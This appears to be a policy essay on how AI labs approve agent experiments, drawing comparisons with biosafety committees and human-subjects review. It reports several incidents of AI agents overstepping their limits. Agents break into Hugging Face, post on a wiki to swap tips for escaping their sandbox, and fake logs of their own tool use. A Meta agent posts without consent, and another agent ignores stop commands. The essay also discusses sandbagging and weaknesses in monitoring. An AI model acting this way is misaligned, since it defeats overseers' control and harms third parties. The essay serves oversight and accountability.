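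Finally, some changes should end the approval, much as biologists must return to their committee to amend a protocol. Sensible triggers include a new model inside the agent, a new network connection or credential, any change to the list of fixed parts, and moving the evolved agent to a different project. A successor model should also count as new, and it should have no access to tools outside its sandbox until the lab has tested it. A jump in capability could be another trigger. If the plan predicted that the agent would reach 35% on a benchmark and it reaches 50%, the reviewer was wrong about something important. But scores can't be the only trigger, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging.

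OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases already apply part of this idea to the largest training runs. Extending it to every experiment in which agents work on agents would be too much, because agents already log three times as many hours as people and reviewers would soon be approving changes they had not read. It would make more sense to reserve human checkpoints for loops that feed their own results into the next round, and for anything that trains or copies a model.

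Someone other than the researcher should also decide whether the experiment continues. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an academic study, Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code, run the experiments and analyse the data, and the author reviewed all of that work. Review by the author is a reasonable way to check a paper for mistakes, but a weaker way to decide whether a loop should carry on, because the results may be most exciting just when the budget runs out.

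## Have lab staff acted without approval, and who would find out?

A brief search found no public case of an AI lab researcher running an agent experiment without required approval. The 2026 incidents that Scientific American compares all began in tests that the organisations had set up themselves.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that lab staff never act without approval. An experiment counts as unapproved only if a rule required approval, and until September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule requiring a named person to approve an individual run. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines now contain such a rule, but they cover the company's largest training runs, which need so many chips and people that nobody could start one secretly. A small test of a helpful-only model would be much easier to start without telling anyone, and outsiders don't know whether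 any rule covers it.

The closest thing to a lead is a letter to OpenAI from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. An employee switching off a monitor without permission would come close to an unapproved experiment. But Casar does not say who disconnected the monitors, and a team may have had permission to do it.

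### Two changes to Grok

The best-known cases of lab staff getting around a review come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and involve a product, the chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Grok began making claims about violence against white South Africans when users on the social network X asked it about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change was made at about 3:15 in the morning and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Somebody had circumvented xAI's code review process for such changes.

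xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. That time the prompt had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI said that an employee had added the instruction without asking.

If xAI's account is right, staff at a major lab twice changed a system with a huge audience without going through review, and any steps the company took after the first change in February did not prevent the second in May. Research set-ups may well be no better protected, since fewer people look at them and starting a risky run can take as little as editing a configuration file. But this is an inference from a different kind of system, because neither change was an experiment and Grok was answering questions rather than carrying out long tasks. The only evidence that nobody senior had agreed to the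 changes is xAI's own statement, and the company had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation because its chatbot's behaviour was embarrassing.

Users quickly noticed the change in May because they were talking to Grok, but an agent in a research cluster has no public users who would notice a change. xAI's remedies included further checks on employees and publishing Grok's system prompts for anyone to review. Publication makes sense for a page of instructions to a public chatbot, but a lab could hardly publish the configuration of every hacking test.

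### An agent that posted by itself

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta, rather than a member of staff, acted without approval in what is often described as a rogue agent incident. *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* (Landymore) recounts how a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's consent. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could access sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

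A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data. The spokesperson pointed out that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee who acted on the answer knew it came from a bot and could have checked it. That is a fair point about that employee, but it doesn't explain why the agent could post before the engineer had agreed.

No employee appears to have broken an approval rule here. Meta had supplied the agent and the engineer used it for ordinary work, so this was a case of an agent overstepping its bounds during internal use. That makes it useful evidence about what can go wrong with a permitted agent, but it tells us almost nothing about whether researchers start experiments they shouldn't. The damage also happened because a person trusted the agent, and a sealed sandbox would not have prevented that once the agent's answer was on the forum.

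Landymore also mentions an experiment by Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta. In February, Yue described giving an agent called OpenClaw control of her own computer, where it nearly wiped out her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. There is no sign that she needed anyone's permission, since the computer and email were hers. The public knows about the experiment because she posted about it. Someone who had done the same thing with an unreleased model would have much less reason to post.

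### What logs and colleagues could reveal

An unapproved experiment would leave traces inside the lab, because someone has to load the model and use computing power to run it. If the lab records which account loaded which model and which filters were off, it has evidence of who ran the experiment.

How easily anyone would notice an unapproved experiment depends mostly on its size. A large training run would stand out, but a small evaluation might not. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a single benchmark in July, so hardly anyone would notice an extra 50. Even when OpenAI searched company-wide for the research models behind the Hugging Face break-in, it missed one at first.

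Logs eventually exposed some of the summer's incidents. At AISI, the first sign was unusual data leaving a test machine. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned unusual activity involving the accounts and credentials that control access to its systems. Strange agent behaviour triggered both alerts, so neither system would have reacted to an unapproved run in which the agents behaved normally. To catch such a run, a lab would have to compare its logs with a list of approved experiments, and no lab appears to have publicly described such a list.

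The logs also have to be accurate. METR estimated that agents had successfully faked records of their own tool use in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, although all the cases it found were small trials that were easy to spot. In October 2026 METR argued that labs should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. That month it also published the results of a three-week exercise in which two testers, one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The testers were looking at misbehaving models, but a researcher who wanted to hide a run would benefit from some of the same weaknesses, and might also have permission to change the logging.

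A colleague can notice things that a program would miss. Someone on the same team knows what the researcher was meant to be working on, and may ask why a job is using a model with its safeguards removed. But like the security team, the colleague can't tell whether an odd run was approved unless the lab has written down which experiments need approval and which have it. Without that record, most people will assume that somebody agreed to the run.

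*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that governance of the most advanced systems inside AI companies "appears absent". The report, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed written rules on who may use those systems and under what conditions. It also proposed a dedicated team to supervise internal use and a separate board to oversee the decisions. These proposals cover the use of whole systems, so a lab would need more detailed rules for individual experiments. Still, if a lab listed who may run a helpful-only model and for what purposes, a worried colleague could check whether someone's use of it was allowed.

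The colleague then needs somewhere to report the concern. The natural choice is a manager, but the manager may have wanted the experiment. An anonymous channel avoids that problem, although in a team of five it may be obvious who used it. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff knew of problems well before the public did. A letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that, inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee was apparently talking about misbehaving agents rather than misbehaving researchers, but staff would hear about either in the same way.

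### The message board that outsiders found

Outsiders can sometimes discover an experiment that its lab has not disclosed. On 4 September 2026, four researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It documents about 18,000 posts by agents on public websites, mostly on one German-language programming wiki that hardly anybody had used for years. The agents were working on timed web-lookup tasks and were supposed to read web pages without posting anything. They posted anyway, using the wiki to swap answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names the agents gave themselves and reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own.

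The agents first managed to post on 24 May. The volunteers who look after the wiki were the first people known to have noticed. According to collusion.wiki's timeline, the wiki's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages on 19 June. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited on 21 June. The agents' edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few at the start of July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited.

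The researchers concluded from this pattern that OpenAI had found the message board and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, and OpenAI's public statement did not say when the company learned of the board. If they are right, then by 27 June, when on-call staff decided that the ExploitGym evaluation could continue, people at OpenAI had known for several days that agents were leaving notes for one another. Sydney Von Arx, one of the four researchers, has said she doubts the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That seems too strong, because the researchers believe a different group of agents carried out the attack. Telling the on-call engineers would probably have helped more than telling the public.

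*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Reuters report in which unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than the accusation about executives.

OpenAI said it considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. It promised a reporting framework within weeks. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's conduct a cover-up. He points out that OpenAI left the wiki out of its August report on the Hugging Face attack and out of its reply to a congressional letter that, in his reading, had clearly asked about such incidents. The reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation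 activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, which Casar quotes, but didn't describe or count them. The lack of an industry standard might excuse OpenAI for not volunteering the information, but it is a poor excuse for leaving it out of an answer to Congress.

The wiki incident does not appear to have been an unapproved experiment. OpenAI had assigned the tasks, but the agents went beyond what it had permitted. The outside researchers could read the posts because the wiki keeps old versions of its pages, but they could not see the agents' reasoning, tell whether the run was for training or testing, or learn who had approved it.

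According to Mowshowitz, the researchers found message boards partly by asking an OpenAI model where it would look for them. The search has since widened, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, one of them a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and the volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company. One of the finds could come from an experiment that nobody at the lab had approved, and it would look the same as the rest. An unapproved experiment that stayed inside its sandbox would leave nothing on the web for volunteers to find.

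### An inquiry on the company's terms

Investigators whom a lab lets in can see much more. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack by two members of METR's staff and one researcher from Redwood. The terms appear in METR's report:

- Time: two days at OpenAI's offices, which grew to six after OpenAI invited the investigators back twice.
- Dates: 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later.
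- Questions: seven, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed.
- Out of scope: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, as well as whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.
- Publication: OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the inquiry.
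- Money: METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

The out-of-scope list matters most for understanding how OpenAI decides on experiments. The investigators could establish what about 1,200 agents had done and why, but not who had approved the evaluation, who had heard the earlier warnings, or who had let the tests resume on 7 July. The dates also left out the wiki, where the agents had almost stopped posting four days before the period began. OpenAI said it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day. That is a sensible starting point for studying the attack, but a bad one for studying what the company knew.

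Several critics thought the terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. Casar objected to "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan it was like investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said groups like METR depend on the labs for access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply before they lose it. He wanted dozens of investigators who had no relationship with the labs to protect, and who were given as much time and access as they needed.

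METR's own standards support some of this criticism. The day before the agreement, it had published its view of what a proper investigation of such an incident requires. According to The Decoder's summary, the requirements included complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and weeks or months of work. METR got about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. There was so much text that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

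METR acknowledged the pressure that Krueger described. It wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, that it had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that these concerns had affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. But it stood by its substantive conclusions. It said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had shared more data when the investigators pointed out gaps, and that any redactions important to those conclusions were disclosed in the report. METR thinks the inquiry sets a strong precedent, and Platformer noted that OpenAI was under no obligation to make so much detail public.

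Both sides have a good case, because they are mostly judging different things. The inquiry is a far better study of the agents than anything OpenAI would have published alone, and METR's candour about the terms lets readers judge it. It also seems to have helped METR keep its access to OpenAI, since METR later got three weeks to test the company's monitoring and published a critical result. But the inquiry did very little to check the company's decisions, because OpenAI had excluded them. Even when there is goodwill between the parties, a lab is least likely to invite questions about the decisions that embarrass it most.

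Fortune (2026) concluded that the United States needs a regulator with the power to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. Without one, members of Congress have questioned OpenAI by letter. Blumenthal asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and produce records. Hawley said the decision to keep testing after agents had misbehaved was reckless. The senators' questions address who approved what much more directly than METR's seven questions did.

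### What the law requires

Three sets of rules could force a lab to disclose something about its internal experiments. The table is based on Kwon and Casper's comparison of the law in January 2026. The EU deadlines come from Nolan, and the EU whistleblower entry comes from a separate directive.

| Rules | Internal use | Deadline for reporting an incident | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days | Protection for "covered employees" |
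| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries, plus registration of developers | 72 hours | No protection in the act |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those solely for scientific research | 15 days, or two for the most severe | Protection for people who report breaches, due to apply from August 2026 |

None of these rules requires approval of an experiment, and their reporting duties are narrow. SB 53's duty applies to a "critical safety incident", and most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. One further clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met that condition, but the agents posting quiz answers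 on a wiki almost certainly did not. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan in September 2026 that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover either event.

The EU's rules may have had more effect. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki episode, which OpenAI had left out of its reply to members of Congress. The Commission would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI knew of the board on 21 June and the 15-day limit applied, the report was due by 6 July. It is unclear whether the episode counted as a serious incident under the AI Act, so OpenAI may have reported it out of caution.

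Whistleblower protection matters more for unapproved experiments, because a colleague is probably the person most likely to know about one. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and forbids them to retaliate. But it defines a "covered employee" as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a strange run on the next team may not qualify. The law also protects only disclosures about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a violation of the act. A report that a colleague ran a hacking agent without permission might not fit either category.

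SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If that framework required a second person to approve certain experiments, running one without approval could break California law, and a covered employee who reported it would have protection. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep such a rule out of the framework.

Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot easily ask about systems they don't know exist. Public products lead to complaints, news stories and outside research, but internal systems lead to none of these unless something escapes. Through its registration requirement, New York learns which companies are developing frontier models but not what they are running. California receives summaries of risk without the underlying test results, and neither state can independently verify what it receives. Periodic reports are also poorly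 suited to experiments, because dozens of runs can start and finish between quarterly summaries.

Nolan reported in September 2026 that there was still no American law requiring OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. The RAISE Act was not due to take effect until January 2027. Blumenthal argued in his letter for mandatory independent auditing under his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The version that Kwon and Casper analysed would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights, but enforcement would apply only once the company released a system externally. OpenAI never intended to release the main research model in the Hugging Face attack.

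## How do biosafety committees decide on dangerous laboratory work?

At most US universities, a researcher who wants to modify a dangerous virus must describe the experiment in writing and wait for a committee to approve it. The committee looks at the plan, the laboratory and the people who will do the work. Biologists have used this kind of experiment-level review for about fifty years.

### From a moratorium to local committees

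In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Worries about safety soon followed. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, one reason was that many of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. After discussions at two conferences in 1973, scientists appealed for a voluntary moratorium until an international meeting could assess the dangers.

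That meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Individual scientists organised it, as Imperiale and Casadevall note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). By then the debate had moved from whether the research should happen to what conditions it should meet. The participants agreed that researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment, and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

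The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up a central advisory committee on recombinant DNA in 1974. NIH's 1976 guidelines required the institutions it funded to create institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Some cities did not want to leave oversight of the research to NIH. Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first to regulate it, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, came to treat it as an urban public health issue.

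NIH began moving decisions from the centre to the local committees when it revised its rules in 1978. Over the next few years it cut duplicate reviews and exempted some kinds of experiment. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the loosening to a better understanding of the risks. Biologists started with strict rules and later relaxed them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tightened theirs in 2026 after their agents had broken into other people's computers.

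### Who has to follow the rules

NIH enforces its guidelines through funding. An institution that receives any NIH support for recombinant research must apply the guidelines to all its recombinant research, including projects it funds without NIH money. If the institution breaks them, NIH can suspend or end funding for its recombinant research, or require advance NIH approval for every recombinant project there.

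A company that takes no NIH money doesn't have to follow the guidelines, though NIH encourages it to. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research directly but passed none, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. Some cities partly make up for the lack of a federal law with their own rules.

The guidelines also leave out a good deal of dangerous biology. They apply to recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so they may not cover a laboratory that grows an unmodified pathogen, although most committees review such work anyway.

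### The tiers

The current guidelines, which NIH last revised in April 2024, sort experiments into six categories.

| Category | Permission required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major actions | NIH director and IBC, before the start | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control |
| Highly potent toxins, and repeats of approved major actions | NIH's Office of Science Policy and IBC, before the start | Cloning the gene for a toxin that kills at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight |
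| Human gene transfer | IBC and all other required authorities, before the start | A gene therapy trial |
| Work that needs committee approval | IBC, before the start | Modifying a virus that causes human disease |
| Work that needs notice | Notice to the IBC as the work starts; the committee reviews it afterwards | Combining genetic material from harmless bacteria |
| Exempt work | None, and no registration | Buying genetically modified mice |

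For a major action, NIH must also publish the proposal and allow at least 15 days for public comment.

If NIH's guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, a biosafety committee may not authorise it until NIH has set the containment requirements. Under the AI labs' published policies before September 2026, an agent experiment that no rule mentioned could go ahead.

### One protocol, from registration to incident report

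Suppose a researcher wants to add a gene for a glowing protein to dengue virus and use the modified virus to track infections in mice. The biosafety committee would have to approve this experiment before it starts.

The researcher makes the first risk assessment, starting with the organism. NIH sorts biological agents into four risk groups by the danger they pose to healthy adults. Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents, such as dengue, cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment.

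Then the researcher considers the experiment itself, including how much virus it will involve, how the virus could spread and what the added gene might change. NIH tells researchers to assume at first that a transferred gene will work as it did in its original organism. It also warns that a combination can be more dangerous than any of its parts. NIH describes risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process".

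The assessment leads to one of four biosafety levels, each of which combines laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features. Researchers often confuse these levels, which set the precautions for a particular experiment, with the risk groups, which classify organisms. For example, researchers may grow dengue virus in cell cultures at level 2, but NIH recommends stronger containment when they inject it into animals. An AI lab that reviewed only the model would similarly miss risks that depend on the experiment.

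The researcher then signs and dates a registration document that lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the organisms that will carry them, any foreign protein the researcher hopes to produce, and the containment conditions.

The committee must have at least five members, who together can judge both the technology and the risk to the public. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. They might be local health officials. Anyone who works on the project or has a direct financial interest in it can answer the committee's questions but can't take part in the decision.

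The members assess the containment themselves instead of relying on the researcher's assessment. They also consider the facilities, the procedures and the training of the staff. Afterwards the committee notifies the researcher of its decision, and anyone can ask the institution for the minutes. Boston University's *January 21, 2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025), for example, list the members present and record a vote on the previous minutes of ten in favour, none against and three abstentions. The meeting lasted 42 minutes. Outsiders would learn more about who decided from even a record this sparse than from what OpenAI has disclosed about its restart on 7 July.

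Review continues after approval. Institutions must appoint a biological safety officer if they work at biosafety level 3 or 4, grow more than ten litres of modified organisms, or use gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a population). The officer sits on the committee, inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and advises researchers. In the dengue example, the institution would need an officer if the committee moved the mouse work to level 3.

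If the researcher later wants to use a different strain or add another gene, the committee must approve the change first. Lowering containment below what the guidelines specify generally requires NIH's approval too, so a sympathetic committee can't waive a precaution on its own.

The researcher must report significant accidents and any violations of the guidelines to NIH within 30 days. Some exposures must be reported immediately, including any potential exposure at level 3 or 4. The committee may then have to work out what happened. According to Boston University's *March 2021 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2021), members discussed positive Covid tests among people in a laboratory that had bought inactivated virus. A member doubted that inactivated material could have caused them. A compliance specialist said the laboratory was copying the virus's genetic material, so contamination could turn a screening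 test positive. The university reported the cases to the city's health commission anyway.

### How well the committees perform

There is little good evidence on whether IBCs catch dangerous plans. Their decisions are scattered across many institutions, and outsiders currently have to file Freedom of Information Act requests to see the incident reports sent to NIH. A low number of reported accidents could mean that committees work well or that laboratories don't report everything.

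Most of the available evidence is professional opinion. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026 and published some of their comments. Several respondents wanted institutional biosafety committees to have the same standing as the committees that review research on humans and animals, which suggests they have less now. In the comment that other respondents supported most, one person complained of "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" among institutions. Another worried about administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. One wanted the law to stop institutions from declaring their own facilities safe after a major breach, much as critics of the AI labs object to a company deciding alone when to restart.

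These are individual complaints, and people with complaints may be more likely to leave comments. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a larger survey in 2024, which 541 of the 1,096 people who received it answered. It covered how well people knew the policies on especially risky research and how effective they thought those policies were. Such a survey can reveal confusion about the rules, but someone would have to re-review a sample of committees' decisions to measure how often they approve something they should have refused.

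### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, Mohsan Saeed and colleagues at Boston University posted a paper about a coronavirus they had built by putting the Omicron variant's spike protein on the original strain. They wanted to know why Omicron caused milder illness than the original. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it. After the Daily Mail reported that scientists had created a deadly new strain, an NIH official told the news site Stat that the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency beforehand.

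The university told Zimmer and Mueller (2022), who covered the case for The New York Times, that its own safety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the experiments. The team worked in a level 3 laboratory. The university also said the scientists would have stopped immediately and reported their work if the virus had shown signs of gaining new abilities.

The NIH guidelines applied regardless of who paid for the work, and the university could satisfy them through its institutional biosafety committee. The dispute was over a separate federal policy, the P3CO framework, which said funders should flag proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen and send them to a special committee. The framework applied only to federally funded work, and the university said it had used its own money.

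NIH was not satisfied at first, because the paper acknowledged NIH grants. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the NIH official complained that the researchers' grant application had not specified this direction. The agency then wrote to ask how five grants related to the experiments. The university replied that two had paid for shared equipment and that the researchers had cited the other three by mistake, according to *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request* in The Brink, the university's research news site. NIH does not appear to have published a conclusion.

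Whether national experts should have examined a hybrid coronavirus thus depended on who had paid for which parts of the work. This is a bad way to decide, since the virus would be equally dangerous no matter who paid. Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that the team's director insisted the team had no duty to tell the funder, but admitted that it was "a murky world".

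Scientists disagreed about the danger partly because they compared the hybrid with different viruses. The university called the hybrid less dangerous because the original strain had killed all the mice. But Omicron had killed none, so the hybrid was much deadlier than the variant then circulating. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, did not consider the experiment particularly risky, because people had already been exposed to far more evolved versions of the virus. Syra Madad, who sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the experiment seemed to warrant P3CO review. Bloom and Madad could both be right, because a review may be worthwhile even if it ends in approval.

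Federal practice was also inconsistent. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had infected mice with a similar hybrid, and the agency's internal committees had decided that P3CO did not apply. The agency explained that it had set out to learn how the virus worked, not to make it more potent. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins objected that what matters is whether researchers could anticipate a more dangerous virus. He is surely right, and the same applies to agents, since nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face.

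CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review* reports that the city commission had approved the scientists' protocol in March 2020. Omicron did not appear until late 2021, so that protocol can't have named it. The commission later checked whether the research had stayed within that approval. It is unclear whether a later amendment covered the hybrid or the original wording was broad enough to include it. If an approval is too broad, a researcher can change the experiment a great deal without needing an amendment.

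### The changes proposed in 2026

In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend review to unmodified organisms that cause human disease and to toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread). It would end review of genetically modified plants. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH does not appear to have published a final version yet.

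The draft has three tiers of approval. NIH and the IBC would both have to approve work on new agents with no established risk group or recommended containment. The full IBC would approve most other higher-risk work. For lower-risk work, including unmodified Group 2 organisms and well-understood cell lines, one member or a small group could approve the project on the committee's behalf, which NIH does not allow today.

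NIH presents this as a way of removing red tape, and it would save committees time, but it might mean more work for some researchers. Under the current guidelines, they can start certain low-risk experiments as soon as they file a notice. Under the draft, they would have to wait for a delegated reviewer's approval. ABSA International had proposed a lighter bottom tier, in which some projects would need only registration.

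Other changes would make the system stricter:

- Approval would expire after at most three years, and the researcher would have to submit a new registration.
- Institutions would have to notify NIH within 24 hours of serious incidents, including work done without the required IBC approval.
- Committees would have to post their minutes and incident reports online, where they would stay for at least five years.

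The draft counts work without approval as an incident, so the online reports would form a public record of unapproved biology experiments. No such record exists for AI. NIH also wants a separate centre to collect confidential reports of near misses, and promises not to use them for enforcement unless an organism escaped or infected someone. This is sensible because people are more likely to report a mistake if they won't lose their grant for it. However, the draft would not bind companies that receive no NIH money.

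NIH proposed delegating low-risk decisions, but the White House wants more outside scrutiny of the most dangerous work. Its new policy on risky pathogen research, published in the summer, creates an independent board to review projects that funding agencies used to assess themselves. It also ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) explains. Violators could lose access to new federal life-science grants for five years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, warned that the policy's uncertain wording could make it too loose or too strict.

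### What carries over to agent experiments

Biosafety's system of tiers also suits AI labs, which run far too many harmless experiments for a committee to read every plan. Biologists faced the same problem and exempted some categories of work, so that nobody has to judge each case from scratch. Researchers can also see from the category who must agree before the work starts.

Matching containment to the hazard is equally useful, as long as the hazard assessment covers what the researcher plans to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model already on sale to the public, but it needed more containment on live websites than it would have needed in a sealed sandbox. Similarly, dengue virus needs more containment in mice than in a dish.

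Biologists also know who is responsible at each stage. The researcher is responsible for following the protocol, the committee for approving it and the safety officer for inspecting the work. When OpenAI's staff repaired the package service in July, a rule on amendments could have required someone to approve the new set-up before the agents returned.

AI labs would find the agreed hazard classes much harder to copy. Two committees in different states can look up dengue and find the same risk group, and that group will probably be the same next year. Classes do sometimes change. In January 2025 the chair of Boston University's committee told members that federal agencies had moved the Covid virus down to level 2, but that was about five years after the virus appeared, and AI companies replace their models within months. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are only a partial substitute, since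 they concern severe harm and other labs set different thresholds. Biological review was least reliable in Boston, where the organism was new and nobody could be sure how it would behave, and a lab faces the same uncertainty every time it tests an unreleased model.

Biological experiments are also slow enough for a committee to keep track of them. Boston University's committee met on 10 December 2024 and then on 21 January 2025, and a six-week wait may be tolerable for a project that will last years. An AI researcher can change an experiment in minutes by editing a file, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on one benchmark. A committee could approve a class of runs together, as an IBC approves one protocol for many mice, but the runs may differ much more than the mice do.

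Agents are easier to review than pathogens in some ways. A lab can record everything an agent writes, replay a run from the middle, and stop thousands of agents within seconds if they are still on its own machines, none of which is possible with an infection. But an agent, unlike a virus, can read its instructions and look for a way out of its sandbox. A safety cabinet that holds one strain of dengue will very probably hold the next, but reviewers can't assume that the sandbox they used for last year's model will contain a newer one.

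## How does human-subjects review decide, and does it cover agent experiments?

Human-subjects review protects the people a researcher studies, and most agent experiments do not study people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, but neither lab was doing research on the people affected. An IRB following the US rules would probably have concluded that neither case required its review.

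Those rules are known as the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal agencies. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) contains the full regulation, and the department's summary page, *45 CFR 46 (Common Rule)* (2026), still lists the 2018 version as the latest revision.

### Who counts as a human subject

Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and it can include testing and evaluation. A living person is a human subject if a researcher studies information obtained by intervening or interacting with them, for instance by giving them a drug, changing their surroundings or talking to them. They are also a human subject if a researcher obtains or uses private information that identifies them, such as a medical record.

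The words "about whom" mean that a person is a subject only if the study collects information about them. A nurse who hands out pills in a drug trial deals with the researchers every day but isn't a subject unless the trial also collects information about nurses.

### What the board has to find

A board may approve a study only if it meets all of these criteria:

- The design minimises the risks to subjects.
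- The remaining risks are reasonable given any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of subjects is fair, with particular care over people who are easy to pressure, such as prisoners and children.
- The researchers get informed consent and document it, unless the board waives this.
- Where appropriate, the researchers monitor the data to keep subjects safe, and they protect subjects' privacy.

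To waive consent, the board must find that the study poses minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or in routine examinations. It must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver and that the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain the study to the subjects afterwards.

The board should not consider the long-range effects of applying the study's findings, such as effects on public policy. For a test of how well a model can break into computers, this would exclude the obvious worry that the results might help attackers.

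A study can take one of three routes.

| Route | What qualifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed kinds of low-risk study, such as an anonymous survey | Nobody named, though some kinds need a limited check by the board |
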